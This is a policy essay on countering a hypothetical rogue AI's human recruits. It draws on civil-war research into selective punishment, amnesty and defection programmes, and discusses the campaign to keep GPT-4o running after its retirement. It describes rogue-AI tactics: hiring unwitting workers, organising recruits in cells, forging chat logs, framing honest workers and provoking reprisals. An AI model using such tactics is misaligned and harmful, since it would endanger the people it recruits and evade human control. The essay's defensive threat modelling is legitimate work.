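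Most people who are attached to an AI do nothing like this. The clearest example of what they do is Keep4o, a campaign to save OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Users protested as soon as OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

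OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February. OpenAI stood by the decision, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though Clubic calculates that this could be 800,000 people. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. The campaign was still going in October. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that GPT-4o could survive without the company.

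Attachment was only part of the motive. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% argued that nothing else was as good. The last figure matters to an incumbent that hopes to win over attached recruits with a safer AI. The campaign continued even after OpenAI offered newer models with an adjustable, friendlier tone.

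GPT-4o was a commercial product, and nobody appears to have shown that it organised the campaign. The parallel with a rogue AI is therefore limited to how people might react to losing a model they care about. Some would probably resist an order to shut it down, and threatening them might only confirm their belief that the authorities were cruel. A friend or relative might have more success persuading them to leave, particularly if they could do so without denouncing the AI.

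### Convinced recruits

Unlike an attached recruit, who wants to keep a particular AI, a convinced recruit would help any AI with the same aims. They might think that machines would govern better than people, or that an AI has a right to be free. There seems to be no documented case of an AI convincing someone in this way and using them to commit a crime. The closest example in Krook is hypothetical. A user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it sets up a pyramid scheme with weekly meetings and a small cult religion to inspire the members.

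Recruits acting out of conviction would be hard to bribe. They might leave if they found out that the AI had lied to them, or if they could pursue their cause lawfully. They could be the most valuable witnesses, since an AI might give its most dangerous jobs to the people least likely to betray it. But Krook also imagines AI agents organized like terrorist cells, each with its own human workers and no knowledge of the others. Even the most devoted follower could then identify only a few people.

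### Which methods would suit which recruits

The table matches the five kinds of recruit with the incumbent's main methods. Selective punishment depends on what the individual did. Amnesty is a promise not to punish a whole class of people for past acts if they stop. Leniency is a lighter penalty for one person in exchange for evidence against others. Every entry is an inference from the recruits' motives and knowledge.

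| Recruit | Selective punishment | Amnesty | Leniency | Reward for information | Induced distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting worker | Poor. Fear of prison cannot deter somebody who sees no crime. | Limited. They have done nothing that needs forgiving, but a public promise may calm them. | Poor. They face no penalty to reduce. | Good. A small payment could make it worth reporting an odd job. | Good. A warning that the client may be an AI could be enough. |
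| Knowing hireling | Good. They already weigh pay against risk. | Fair. It helps those who want to stop but fear their past. | Good if they know other recruits, poor if they know only a chat window. | Good, but they may invent information. | Good. They will not work if they doubt they will be paid. |
| Coerced recruit | Poor. It adds a second threat and keeps them away from the police. | Good if protection comes with it. | Fair. It helps, but bargaining takes time they may not have. | Poor. Money does not remove the threat. | Fair. They may realise that the AI will never stop making demands. |
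| Attached recruit | Poor. They may see it as a sacrifice for someone they love. | Fair if they need not denounce the AI. | Poor. Giving evidence feels like betrayal. | Poor, for the same reason. | Uncertain. Proof of manipulation could break the bond or make them defend it. |
| Convinced recruit | Mixed. Prison stops the person but may inspire others. | Fair for those who already have doubts. | Poor at first, good once they lose faith. | Poor. They are not doing it for money. | Good if the incumbent can prove that the AI lied. |

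An incumbent would often have to choose a method before it knew which kind of recruit it was dealing with. If it mistook a coerced cleaner for a hireling and threatened them with prison, it might drive away somebody who was about to ask for help. Mistaking a hireling for a coerced recruit would do less damage, although a few undeserving people might go free. This is a reason to begin with questions and an offer of protection, at least when nobody is in immediate danger.

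### Where lawful conduct ends

Whether somebody counts as a collaborator depends on both what they did and what they knew. That is enough to decide the cases of the cleaner and the courier, but three other cases are harder.

Someone who publishes an essay arguing that AI systems deserve legal rights has only expressed an opinion, and is not a collaborator even if a rogue AI circulates the essay to win support and the essay helps it. If the writer knowingly accepts money from the AI, a government might reasonably make the payment an offence while leaving the opinion lawful. Encouraging a particular crime is different, and the law requires very little encouragement. According to an English appeal case that Krook cites, a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has done enough. By that standard, telling the cleaner "good, plug it in" could be a crime, but arguing that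 AIs should be free would not be.

In the second case, a user refuses to give up a model that the authorities suspect of being rogue. The suspicion may be wrong, and people often keep using products that officials dislike, so the refusal alone doesn't show that the user is knowingly helping a rogue AI. Asking the model for recipes on a disconnected laptop gives it very little help. A user is a collaborator if they leave it on a networked computer after a court has found that it is attacking power stations, and understand that this gives it computing power and somewhere to hide. If a government banned everybody from keeping a copy, someone who broke only that ban would commit an offence but would not necessarily be helping the AI do harm.

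The third case is a worker who suspects something and does not ask. Krook thinks that a "don't ask questions" approach might count as a guilty mind. The US Supreme Court set out a stricter test in a 2011 patent case, under which the person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Finding a job odd would not meet this test, and oddness is weak evidence of wrongdoing on RentAHuman, where one client offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. A cleaner who has guessed what the device does and tells the AI not to explain meets both conditions. If the cleaner takes the money and says nothing, a court would have to decide whether the silence was a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth.

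Krook would go further and make workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, regardless of what each worker knew. This would remove the distinction between the courier and the cleaner.

### "AI collaborator" as a label for opponents

Calling somebody an AI collaborator could become an easy way to discredit them. A minister might say it of people who protest against a model's shutdown, or a company of customers who complain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to vulnerable users, reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That may be a fair warning about how companies design models, but it could also become an excuse for treating anyone who signs a petition as a risk.

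The Keep4o campaign is one test of the definition by act and knowledge. Suppose investigators later discovered that GPT-4o had been dangerous. The 20,000 people who signed the campaign's petition would not be collaborators for signing it, because signing a petition is lawful and they did not know about the danger. A definition that covered anyone who helped to keep a dangerous AI running could include all of them. The narrower definition therefore protects people well as long as courts apply it strictly.

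Officials who wanted to stretch the definition of a recruit would probably start with the word "help". Public support for a rogue AI could weaken the incumbent, so an official could sincerely believe that an essay on AI rights was doing harm. Lawmakers can prevent some of this by listing the acts that count, such as hosting the AI, moving its money or giving it access to a building. A prosecutor might also stretch the knowledge requirement by arguing that somebody who admired the AI must have known what it was doing. Courts should require other evidence, such as a message in which the AI explained the job.

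A legal definition also does little to protect people outside court. An employer can dismiss somebody over a rumour, and neighbours can shun a family without proof that anyone in it knowingly helped the AI. The AI could make this worse by forging chat logs that show an honest engineer taking its orders, so as to divide its opponents. Prosecutors would then need evidence that is harder to fake from a distance, such as the device still plugged in or a guard who remembers who came in that night.

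## Selective and indiscriminate punishment

A court could jail the cleaner who plugged in the device at the water company, and the news might make other cleaners refuse similar jobs. But if the police also arrested every other cleaner in the building, the honest ones would learn that refusing the AI's money doesn't protect them from arrest, so they would have one less reason to refuse it next time.

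Arresting all the cleaners would be indiscriminate punishment, which falls on people because of their group or location. Most of the research comparing it with selective punishment studies civil wars, where the punishment was often death or the loss of a home. Courts dealing with an AI's recruits would mostly hand out fines, bans and prison terms. The incentives may be similar, but nobody has measured them.

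### Kalyvas's argument

The most influential theory comes from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. It starts from the problem that insurgents and their helpers look like everybody else. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that less than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. An army that cannot find the guilty may punish the people around them instead, hoping that the innocent will restrain the guilty or that the guilty will stop for the sake of the innocent.

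Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate punishment usually fails because a threat deters people only if they can avoid it by complying. When an army burns a whole village, compliance becomes "almost as unsafe as noncompliance". Compliance can even be more dangerous. A Greek villager recalled a German raid during the Second World War that caught only men with no links to the partisans. They had stayed at home because they thought they had nothing to fear, while the men with links had been sleeping outside the village. In occupied Poland, resistance members often had better identity papers than their neighbours, had rehearsed their answers to police questions, and could count on their organisation to hide them or bribe an official.

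Selective punishment requires information from local people, who will not talk if the insurgents can punish them for it afterwards. During the 1971 war in Bangladesh, a man guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout and returned home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped. Getting information therefore depends on control, which is the ability of the incumbent's forces to stay in a place and protect the people who help them. A German commander in Greece reported in 1944 that reprisals were having no noticeable effect because his troops did not hold the areas they had punished. Informers may also lie to settle private scores.

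Armies that don't control an area still have a reason to punish people there at random, since this takes fewer resources than finding out who is guilty. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* makes the same argument and adds that most armed groups eventually switch to selective violence.

Kalyvas lists dozens of wars in which indiscriminate violence seems to have produced new insurgents, but calls the claim that it is counterproductive "a conjecture". Nobody knows how many people would have joined the rebels without the violence. In theory, indiscriminate violence should backfire mainly when a rival can offer its victims protection. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to provoke the army into a campaign of terror, expecting the public to rise up. The army did terrorise people, but it also destroyed the leftists, which left the public with nobody else to turn to.

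### A formula for deterrence

A simplified version of the argument fits on one line:

deterrence = (p_c − p_n) × L

Here p_c is the chance that a collaborator is punished, p_n is the chance that anyone else is punished, and L is the loss from punishment. A person who helps the AI can expect to lose p_c × L, and a person who refuses can expect to lose p_n × L. The difference is the extra loss a person can expect from helping. If the police arrest every cleaner, the two chances are equal and deterrence is zero, however long the sentences are.

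In a hypothetical example, a gig-work company has 100,000 workers, of whom 200 are collaborators. A test catches 90% of the collaborators and wrongly flags 1% of the other workers. If the company punishes everyone the test flags, it punishes 180 collaborators and 998 innocent workers, so about 85% of those punished are innocent.

The test is nonetheless a strong deterrent. If the punishment costs a worker $50,000 in lost earnings, helping the AI adds (0.90 − 0.01) × $50,000, or $44,500, to the worker's expected losses. Few people would take that risk for a small fee. With 20 collaborators instead of 200, about 98% of the people punished would be innocent, but the deterrent would be just as strong, because it depends on the difference between the chances of punishment for a worker who helps the AI and one who doesn't. Justice depends on the share of punished people who are guilty, so it needs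 a separate measure.

A lower catch rate weakens both:

| Share of collaborators caught | Guilty people punished | Innocent people punished | Innocent share | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 998 | 85% | $44,500 |
| 50% | 100 | 998 | 91% | $24,500 |
| 10% | 20 | 998 | 98% | $4,500 |
| 1% | 2 | 998 | 99.8% | $0 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 998 | 99.9% | −$250 |

At 1%, the company would do about as well by choosing people at random. The last row could occur if the AI taught its recruits how to beat the test. Refusing to help the AI would then be slightly riskier than helping it, as refusing was for the Greek villagers who slept at home.

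Repeating the test also makes honest workers more likely to be falsely flagged. If the company ran it every month and the errors fell on workers at random each time, an honest worker would have an 11% chance of at least one false flag within a year and a 45% chance within five years. Almost every collaborator would be caught within five years, but deterrence over that period would still drop to about $27,000, because honest workers would also risk punishment.

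A second check helps far more than a harsher penalty. Suppose an investigator rechecks all 1,178 flagged workers, using different evidence but with the same accuracy. About 162 guilty people and 10 innocent ones would remain flagged. Deterrence would fall only from $44,500 to about $40,500, and 988 innocent people would avoid punishment. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are unrelated. If the AI had forged both the payment records and the chat logs, the second check would add very little.

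The formula leaves out anger, which can make people accept risks they would otherwise avoid, and it assumes workers know the chances. Kalyvas points out that the effect of violence depends on how people perceive it. An incumbent that punishes a few isolated people at random can deter others for a while if everyone assumes the victims were guilty. Officials would therefore have a reason to hide their mistakes, at least until the innocent found a way to prove what had happened.

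### House demolitions in Israel and the Palestinian territories

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) is a rare direct comparison of two kinds of house demolition by the Israeli army during the second Palestinian uprising. In punitive demolitions, the army targeted the homes of suicide attackers and of people it suspected of involvement in attacks, or had detained or convicted for it. It also carried out precautionary demolitions of houses because of their location, such as near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road that settlers used.

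The data cover 628 punitive demolitions and 150 suicide attackers between October 2000 and December 2005. Benmelech and colleagues counted how many attackers came from each of 16 districts each month, then compared months that followed many demolitions with months that followed few. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for changes in violence from year to year, because violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions. Without these adjustments, punitive demolitions appear to be associated with more attacks.

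With the adjustments, each extra punitive demolition reduced the expected number of attackers from that district in the following month by about 6%, while each extra precautionary demolition raised it by about 5%. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of typical variation, reduced the number by 11.7% for punitive demolitions and raised it by 48.7% for precautionary ones. The second figure is much larger mainly because a standard deviation was about eight houses for precautionary demolitions and about two for punitive ones.

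The precautionary result is also weaker than it looks. It is statistically significant only in the district-level data, and only without Rafah, a town where the army destroyed 619 houses in 2004, more than half of all the precautionary demolitions in the data. With Rafah included, the estimate still points towards more attacks but could easily be due to chance. The data on these demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, when just 28 suicide attackers set out.

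The deterrent effect of punitive demolitions was clearest in the first month, then faded towards zero, and it did not reach neighbouring districts. If attackers were weighing the risk to their families, the effect should have spread further, since the army applied the policy everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been short-sighted, or that walking past the ruins every day humiliated people into inaction. Either explanation would make it harder for a government to deter an AI's recruits this way, because recruits scattered across a country would rarely see the ruins.

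The biggest difficulty with the study is its use of the word "selective". Benmelech and colleagues use it because the army chose the houses of known offenders, but the attacker was usually dead by then, and the family lost their home. More than 4,000 people lived in the houses that the army demolished as punishment. The demolitions count as selective under the formula because the threat depended on the choice of the person considering an attack, even though they also punished any relative who knew nothing about it. The study is therefore good evidence that linking a penalty to an act can deter people for a short time, but it doesn't show how well punishing only the guilty would work.

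The paper also cites Kaplan and colleagues (2005), who found that arrests of Palestinian suspects were associated with a significant fall in suicide attacks, while targeted killings were associated with a rise. That study used only changes over time, so something else that changed in the same months could explain the pattern. Still, arrests are much closer than demolitions to what police would do to an AI's recruits.

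### Shelling in Chechnya

The main evidence against Kalyvas comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. The shells came from two bases. At one, which accounted for 71% of the shelling, soldiers followed a doctrine of firing at random times to make movement dangerous. At the other, the shelling mostly resulted from accidents and drunk soldiers firing.

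This gave Lyall something close to an experiment, since neither doctrine nor drunkenness should have had much to do with how rebellious a village was. He paired each shelled village with a similar one that the army had not shelled, matching them on features such as population, poverty, altitude, and the numbers of recent insurgent attacks and Russian raids. He compared attacks in the 90 days before each strike with those in the 90 days after. The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the matched villages. That is about 24% fewer attacks than expected.

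Lyall checked two objections. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, as they should have if insurgents had moved there. The first attack after a strike was most likely in the first two weeks, whereas it should have come later if villagers' anger had taken months to build. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva questioned whether the firing pattern was truly random. Lyall's matching reduces that problem, but it can't remove differences between villages that only Russian officers knew about.

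The shelling did not depend on what anyone had done, so p_c and p_n in the formula were about equal and deterrence should have been close to zero. Yet attacks fell. The formula may leave out a cause other than fear of punishment. Lyall proposes that heavy violence can wreck the insurgents' supplies, and that lighter violence can turn villagers against them. Insurgents who depend on the villagers may then hold back. Kalyvas gives an example of such restraint from Norway, where the resistance rejected aggressive tactics in 1943 because German reprisals would have harmed the population too much.

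Lyall acknowledges that the study covers only the 90 days after each strike and does not address who wins a war. It also cannot compare shelling with an attempt to win people over, because Russia did not seriously try one. Siroky and Dzutsati, who later discussed the same Russian shelling, still describe general agreement that selective violence is more effective.

### Bombing and Phoenix in Vietnam

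Studies of American bombing in Vietnam point the other way. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) used records on individual hamlets to compare who controlled each one before and after the bombing. Planes often bombed places where the communist Viet Cong were already strong, so a simple comparison could overstate how much bombing helped them. The researchers used several statistical methods to correct for this and found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

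Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a better way to isolate the effect of bombing. American computers turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Planners used the grades to help choose where to bomb. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could get different grades and therefore different amounts of bombing. In hamlets near the cut-offs, going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad was present by 27 percentage points. Bombing also increased the Viet Cong's political activity and weakened local government. The result might not hold for hamlets far from a cut-off.

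The Phoenix programme was meant as a selective alternative to indiscriminate punishment. From the late 1960s, American and South Vietnamese officials listed people who worked for the Viet Cong's political organisation and tried to capture them, kill them or persuade them to change sides. Official figures for 1968 to 1972 put the number captured, killed or persuaded at about 82,000, including about 26,000 killed. But local officials had quotas, and their lists included many minor figures and people with no real role.

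Some Vietnamese communist leaders later told the journalist Stanley Karnow that Phoenix had done them great damage. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Phoenix deterred people from joining, since killing and capturing organisers weakens an organisation even if nobody else is afraid. There is also no good comparison group, because the programme ran alongside bombing, ground offensives and offers of amnesty. Phoenix is most useful as a warning about the second column of people in the gig-work example, because a programme can name every target individually and still punish thousands of innocent people if nobody checks the names.

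### Why the results differ

Lyall counted insurgent attacks, while Kocher and colleagues looked at who controlled a hamlet, so both results could be true of the same place. After a village is shelled, its fighters might hide and launch fewer attacks for three months, but anger at the shelling might bring them more recruits a year later. Attacks may also be rare where insurgents fully control a village, because they may not need to attack anyone there.

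The strength of the insurgents probably matters too. By 2005 an estimated 500 to 750 active fighters remained in Chechnya, down from at least 10,000 at the start of the war, and they could do little to protect a village from artillery. The Viet Cong were organised across much of the countryside and could take people in. This difference fits Kalyvas's exception for places where victims have nowhere else to go, but the explanation is fitted to these two wars after the fact, and two wars are too few to test it.

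Villagers may also have understood the violence differently. They cannot tell from random shelling whose behaviour caused it. If an army burns houses after an ambush, they can blame the army for its cruelty or the insurgents for provoking it, and Kalyvas found examples of both. The reason for a demolition is much clearer when it follows a named suspect's arrest, even though the suspect's family suffers.

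Together, the studies support selective punishment over indiscriminate punishment, but not the claim that indiscriminate punishment always backfires. People who want armies to stop shelling villages often argue that it doesn't work, and Lyall concludes that in some wars this argument will be wrong.

### Legal and moral limits

The better argument is that punishing people for what others did is unjust, whatever it achieves. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, forbids collective penalties and punishing a protected person for an offence they did not personally commit. Article 53 forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. According to Benmelech and colleagues, Israeli officials defended house demolitions under that exception, while human rights organisations called them a war crime. Israel's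 Supreme Court repeatedly declined to interfere. Lyall calls random violence against civilians morally abhorrent and notes that it is a crime under both international and Russian law.

A government dealing with an AI's recruits at home might not be in an armed conflict in the legal sense, so the Geneva Conventions might not apply. Ordinary criminal law and human rights law would still apply, and they require courts to presume each defendant innocent until proven guilty. In the gig-work example, a flagged worker has only a 15% chance of being guilty, which is enough to justify questioning them but far too low to convict them.

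Companies can act on much less evidence than courts. A platform could suspend all 1,178 flagged workers at once, and most of them would lose their income without having done anything wrong. They would feel punished even if the company called it a security measure. Under a fair rule, the company would pause only the suspicious jobs, tell the workers why, and have a person review each case within days. It might still have to stop all deliveries to a threatened building for an afternoon, but it should pay the workers for that time.

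### What would change with an AI recruiter

The records of errand marketplaces would already contain some of the information that armies had to get from frightened villagers, so investigators with access to them would depend less on a neighbour's willingness to talk. In Kalyvas's terms, control would mean having trustworthy access to the data as well as police in the street.

The AI could attack the same records. It could lower p_c by coaching recruits to avoid detection, and raise p_n by planting evidence against people who had refused to help. The second tactic might be easier, since one forged payment could put an honest worker under suspicion, and other workers would learn that honesty offers no protection. Some insurgents have ambushed soldiers near a village to provoke reprisals and gain recruits. An AI might try to provoke reprisals in the same way, by making a whole profession or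 neighbourhood look guilty.

If officials were provoked into punishing people indiscriminately, the AI could offer its recruits much of what the Polish resistance offered its members, including false papers, rehearsed answers, advance warning of a raid, and money for a bribe. Finding them somewhere to hide would be harder without other people's help. Freezing the bank account of everyone who had ever accepted an errand from an AI agent would be cheap and quick, but it would give thousands of innocent people a reason to want the AI's protection.

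Insurgents' restraint may explain Lyall's result, but a rogue AI is unlikely to hold back for the same reason. Chechen insurgents lived among the villagers and needed their support. An AI that hires strangers might not care what happens to them, and they would have no village elder to complain on their behalf. The other explanation, damage to the insurgents' supplies, could apply. Closing an errand marketplace for a week would interrupt the AI's recruitment even if it deterred nobody. Officials should judge such a closure as disruption, by how much it slows the AI and how much it harms everyone else.

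Selective punishment would also have to be visible to the people it was meant to deter. In a village, everyone knows whose house the army destroyed and why, but a courier recruited by a rogue AI may never hear that a cleaner it also recruited went to prison. Prosecutors could publish short accounts of proven cases, explaining what the person did and how they could have avoided it. They could also report the cases they dropped. Both steps would make it easier to believe that refusing to help is safe.

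### Strict liability for workers

Fear of punishment cannot deter the courier, who thinks the parcel holds a router. Under Krook's proposal of strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, a court could still convict the courier without proof of a guilty mind.

Krook's introduction and conclusion present the proposal in little detail. The paper's discussion of workers covers two other standards. Under existing English law, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they know at least the essential facts that make it a crime. Krook also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care, so that a worker who accepted a huge money transfer from an AI agent without making any checks could be negligent.

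Strict liability is selective in that it punishes only workers who did the job, but it punishes them regardless of what they knew. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,800 honest workers in the earlier example had unknowingly done a harmful errand, and that investigators could trace 90% of those errands. Strict liability would add about 1,800 of these workers to the people punished, raising the number punished without having knowingly helped from 998 to nearly 2,800. Deterrence of knowing collaborators, the people the rule most needs to deter, would fall slightly, from $44,500 to about $43,600.

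Strict liability would greatly affect honest workers. If one errand in 500 secretly served a rogue AI, and running such an errand carried a 90% chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be $90 per errand. No sensible courier would deliver a parcel for $30 on those terms. The main argument for strict liability is that workers who could tell good errands from bad ones would start checking. Krook makes that argument about AI developers, comparing them with chemical manufacturers. A manufacturer can test its tanks, but a courier usually can't open a sealed parcel, and would have to choose between taking the risk and giving up the work.

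Krook does not discuss how liability would affect reporting, and there seems to be no direct evidence. The effect probably depends on when the worker becomes suspicious. Strict liability might make workers more careful before they accept a job, and more likely to call the police if they notice a problem then, since they have done nothing to be liable for. Those who notice only afterwards may already be liable, which might discourage them from reporting.

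Suppose the courier delivers the parcel, reads about the device the next day, and believes there is a 20% chance that investigators will find them. Under strict liability, with the same $50,000 penalty, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $10,000 and reporting costs the full $50,000. The courier could be a useful witness, but has a good reason to delete their messages instead. If the law punished only people who knew what they were doing, and the courier thought there was a 5% chance that the police would disbelieve them, reporting would have an expected cost of $2,500. Keeping quiet could still have an expected cost of $10,000, because a courier who had hidden the delivery would look guilty.

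The duty of care is a better starting point. It would let workers protect themselves by taking specific steps, such as confirming who the client is, refusing to carry sealed electronics into a restricted building, and reporting anything strange to the platform. Lawmakers would need to spell out those steps, since a vague duty would leave workers guessing, much as strict liability would. If lawmakers chose strict liability anyway, they could exempt anyone who reported a job promptly after learning what it was for. The courier would still have to trust the exemption enough to tell the police about carrying the parcel.

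## Amnesty and defection programmes

An amnesty covers a whole class of people, so a law that exempts couriers who promptly report a bad delivery is a small amnesty. A pardon forgives one named person, often after a conviction. A defection programme helps people get out by providing a message explaining how to leave, a safe place to surrender, and help afterwards. Without such a programme, the people an amnesty covers may never hear of it or may have nowhere to go, and the amnesty then achieves little.

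Demobilisation after a war resembles a defection programme, since fighters hand in their weapons and get help to start a civilian life. But demobilisation usually follows a peace deal, and commanders bring in whole units, whereas a defector leaves alone, during the fighting and against orders. Ross's *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict* places a radio campaign aimed at rebels in central Africa between the two. Its organisers had called the people who came home "returnees", but from 2011 some began to call them "defectors", a change that Ross connects to the growing military role in humanitarian work. The word could matter to someone attached to an AI, who might be willing to go home but not to betray it.

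Some writers have proposed an amnesty for a rogue AI itself if it obeys the law, which is different from forgiving the people who helped it.

### When a recruit would leave

Suppose the cleaner at the water company has plugged in the device, and the AI now offers a second job. If the cleaner stays, they gain w, the pay plus anything else they get from continuing. The police have a chance d of catching them, and the penalty is P, so staying is worth w − dP.

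If the cleaner goes to the police instead, they gain g, which might include protection, a new job or simply relief. The authorities honour the pardon with probability q. If they break their word, punishment is certain, because the cleaner has just confessed. The AI may also retaliate, with probability r and harm H. Leaving is worth g − (1 − q)P − rH, so the cleaner should leave if

g − (1 − q)P − rH > w − dP

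Adding dP to both sides gives

g + (d + q − 1)P − rH > w

The penalty can push either way, depending on whether d + q is more or less than 1. Take a penalty of 10 units and a pardon that the cleaner thinks is 90% reliable:

| Chance of capture if the cleaner stays | d + q − 1 | Effect on leaving when P = 10 | Effect on leaving when P = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 30% | 0.2 | +2 | +4 |

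A cleaner who puts the chance of capture at 5% runs a greater risk by confessing than by staying, since there is a 10% chance that the pardon will fail. Doubling the sentence makes that cleaner more reluctant to come forward. If the cleaner instead puts the chance of capture at 30%, staying is riskier, and a longer sentence becomes a reason to leave.

Whether this is enough depends on the other terms. Suppose g and w are both 2, and the expected harm from retaliation, rH, is 1. With a 5% chance of capture, the left side of the formula is 0.5, which is less than 2, so the cleaner stays. With a 30% chance it is 3, so the cleaner leaves.

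In the formula, an extra percentage point of trust in the pardon encourages defection exactly as much as an extra percentage point of risk from the police. This helps a government that rarely catches recruits, because it may find it easier to keep its promises than to find more recruits. But the formula depends on what the recruit believes, so the government must also give recruits reason to believe it will keep its promises, and the AI could spend months telling them that prosecutors always lie.

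The formula also leaves out a third choice, which is to stop answering the AI and tell nobody. Many recruits would probably prefer this. The AI would lose a helper, but the device would still be plugged in, and the police would not know to look for it.

An amnesty can also tempt people to start working for the AI. A cleaner who expects a 30% chance of capture faces an expected penalty of 3 units for taking a first job, but only 1 if they plan to take the money and then claim the amnesty. Lawmakers can reduce this temptation by limiting the amnesty to acts before a fixed date, by making people hand over what the AI paid them, or by requiring them to report in time to prevent the harm.

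### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Governments granted 297 amnesties in conflicts between 1946 and 2010, but hardly anybody has measured their effects. The best study concerns the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s. The group became notorious for abducting children and making them fight. After an offensive in 2008, its fighters scattered in small groups across the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Local FM stations broadcast "come home" programmes to them, with directions for surrendering safely, interviews with former fighters, and appeals from parents.

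Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, used the way hills block radio signals to isolate the effect of these broadcasts. A hill can block the signal to one valley and leave the next valley clear, for reasons unrelated to the war. Simply comparing places with and without a signal could mislead, because the organisers may have put stations where violence was already changing. The researchers divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres wide and calculated the share of each square that each station reached in each year from 2008 to 2015. They multiplied that share by the station's daily hours of defection messages and added up the results for all stations. Then they compared each square with itself over time, adjusting for its distance from the antennas.

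The researchers also moved the antennas to random places on the map 250 times and reran the analysis each time. The imaginary antennas had no effect on average, which makes it less likely that the result came from the timing of the campaign.

The working paper that preceded the article (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018) reports that about 20 extra minutes of messages a day, in a square with full coverage, reduced deaths by 3% and raised the number of returnees by 1%. Attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces each fell by about 1%. Small doses had almost no effect, but squares with more than an hour a day had nearly 15% fewer deaths and 6% more returnees than squares with no messages.

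*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that the broadcasts prevented roughly 1,151 deaths over the whole period and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 recorded returnees. That is about one returnee in seven, a large share for a few radio stations, even though the working paper had given higher totals of more than 2,200 deaths prevented and 520 returnees. The totals depend on an estimate of what would have happened without any radio, so they are less certain than the direction of the effect.

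Looting by the LRA rose by 1.6% for each extra 20 minutes of messages, and by almost 10% where there was more than an hour a day. The LRA stole more of most things, but the increase was largest for food, so Armand and colleagues think the remaining fighters were mainly trying to survive. They can't rule out that commanders were using the loot to reward people for staying. A rogue AI that was losing couriers might likewise steal more money to pay the rest.

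A typical rise in the cotton price also increased the effect of 20 minutes of broadcast messages on deaths from about 3% to 4%, while a typical rise in the groundnut oil price cut it to about 2%. Higher cotton prices may have improved what a fighter could earn at home, which raises g, and higher groundnut oil prices may have made armed robbery more profitable, which raises w. The researchers could not establish the reason.

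Many listeners had never chosen to join. The LRA abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people for at least a day between 1995 and 2004. For an abductee, w may be close to zero or negative. Abductees stay because deserters risk death and because they fear what their families or the army will do to them at home. A broadcast can correct their fear of going home without having to overcome any belief in the cause. The study is therefore good evidence about coerced recruits, but much weaker evidence about people who work for money. Most of the extra returnees left alone or in pairs, which suggests that an offer can work on people who have no group to leave with.

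Radio broadcasts by former fighters seem to have mattered a good deal. Kenneth Banya, once Kony's chief military adviser, told The Independent that he had heard former commanders describe their welcome, and "these men are not liars, so I trusted them". He said this after the army had captured him, so he had not acted on that trust by surrendering. But Kony took the broadcasts seriously enough to ban all but the most senior commanders from listening to the radio. Good Authority reports that messages worked best when they addressed particular commanders, and that some people who escaped preferred to surrender to American troops because they feared the Ugandan authorities.

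Armand and colleagues surveyed former fighters in northern Congo. About 95% had heard the broadcast messages or heard comrades discussing them, and 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. The survey could not include people who heard the messages and stayed.

### South Vietnam's Open Arms programme

The largest defection programme on record is probably Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms", which South Vietnam started in 1963 at the urging of American and British advisers who had seen similar offers in the Philippines and Malaya. People who left the Viet Cong got a political pardon, 45 to 60 days in a reception centre with lectures and optional job training, and six months' exemption from the army. Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, puts the total at more than 194,000 defectors. Koch had helped develop the programme and wrote the study for RAND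 as a history, not a full evaluation.

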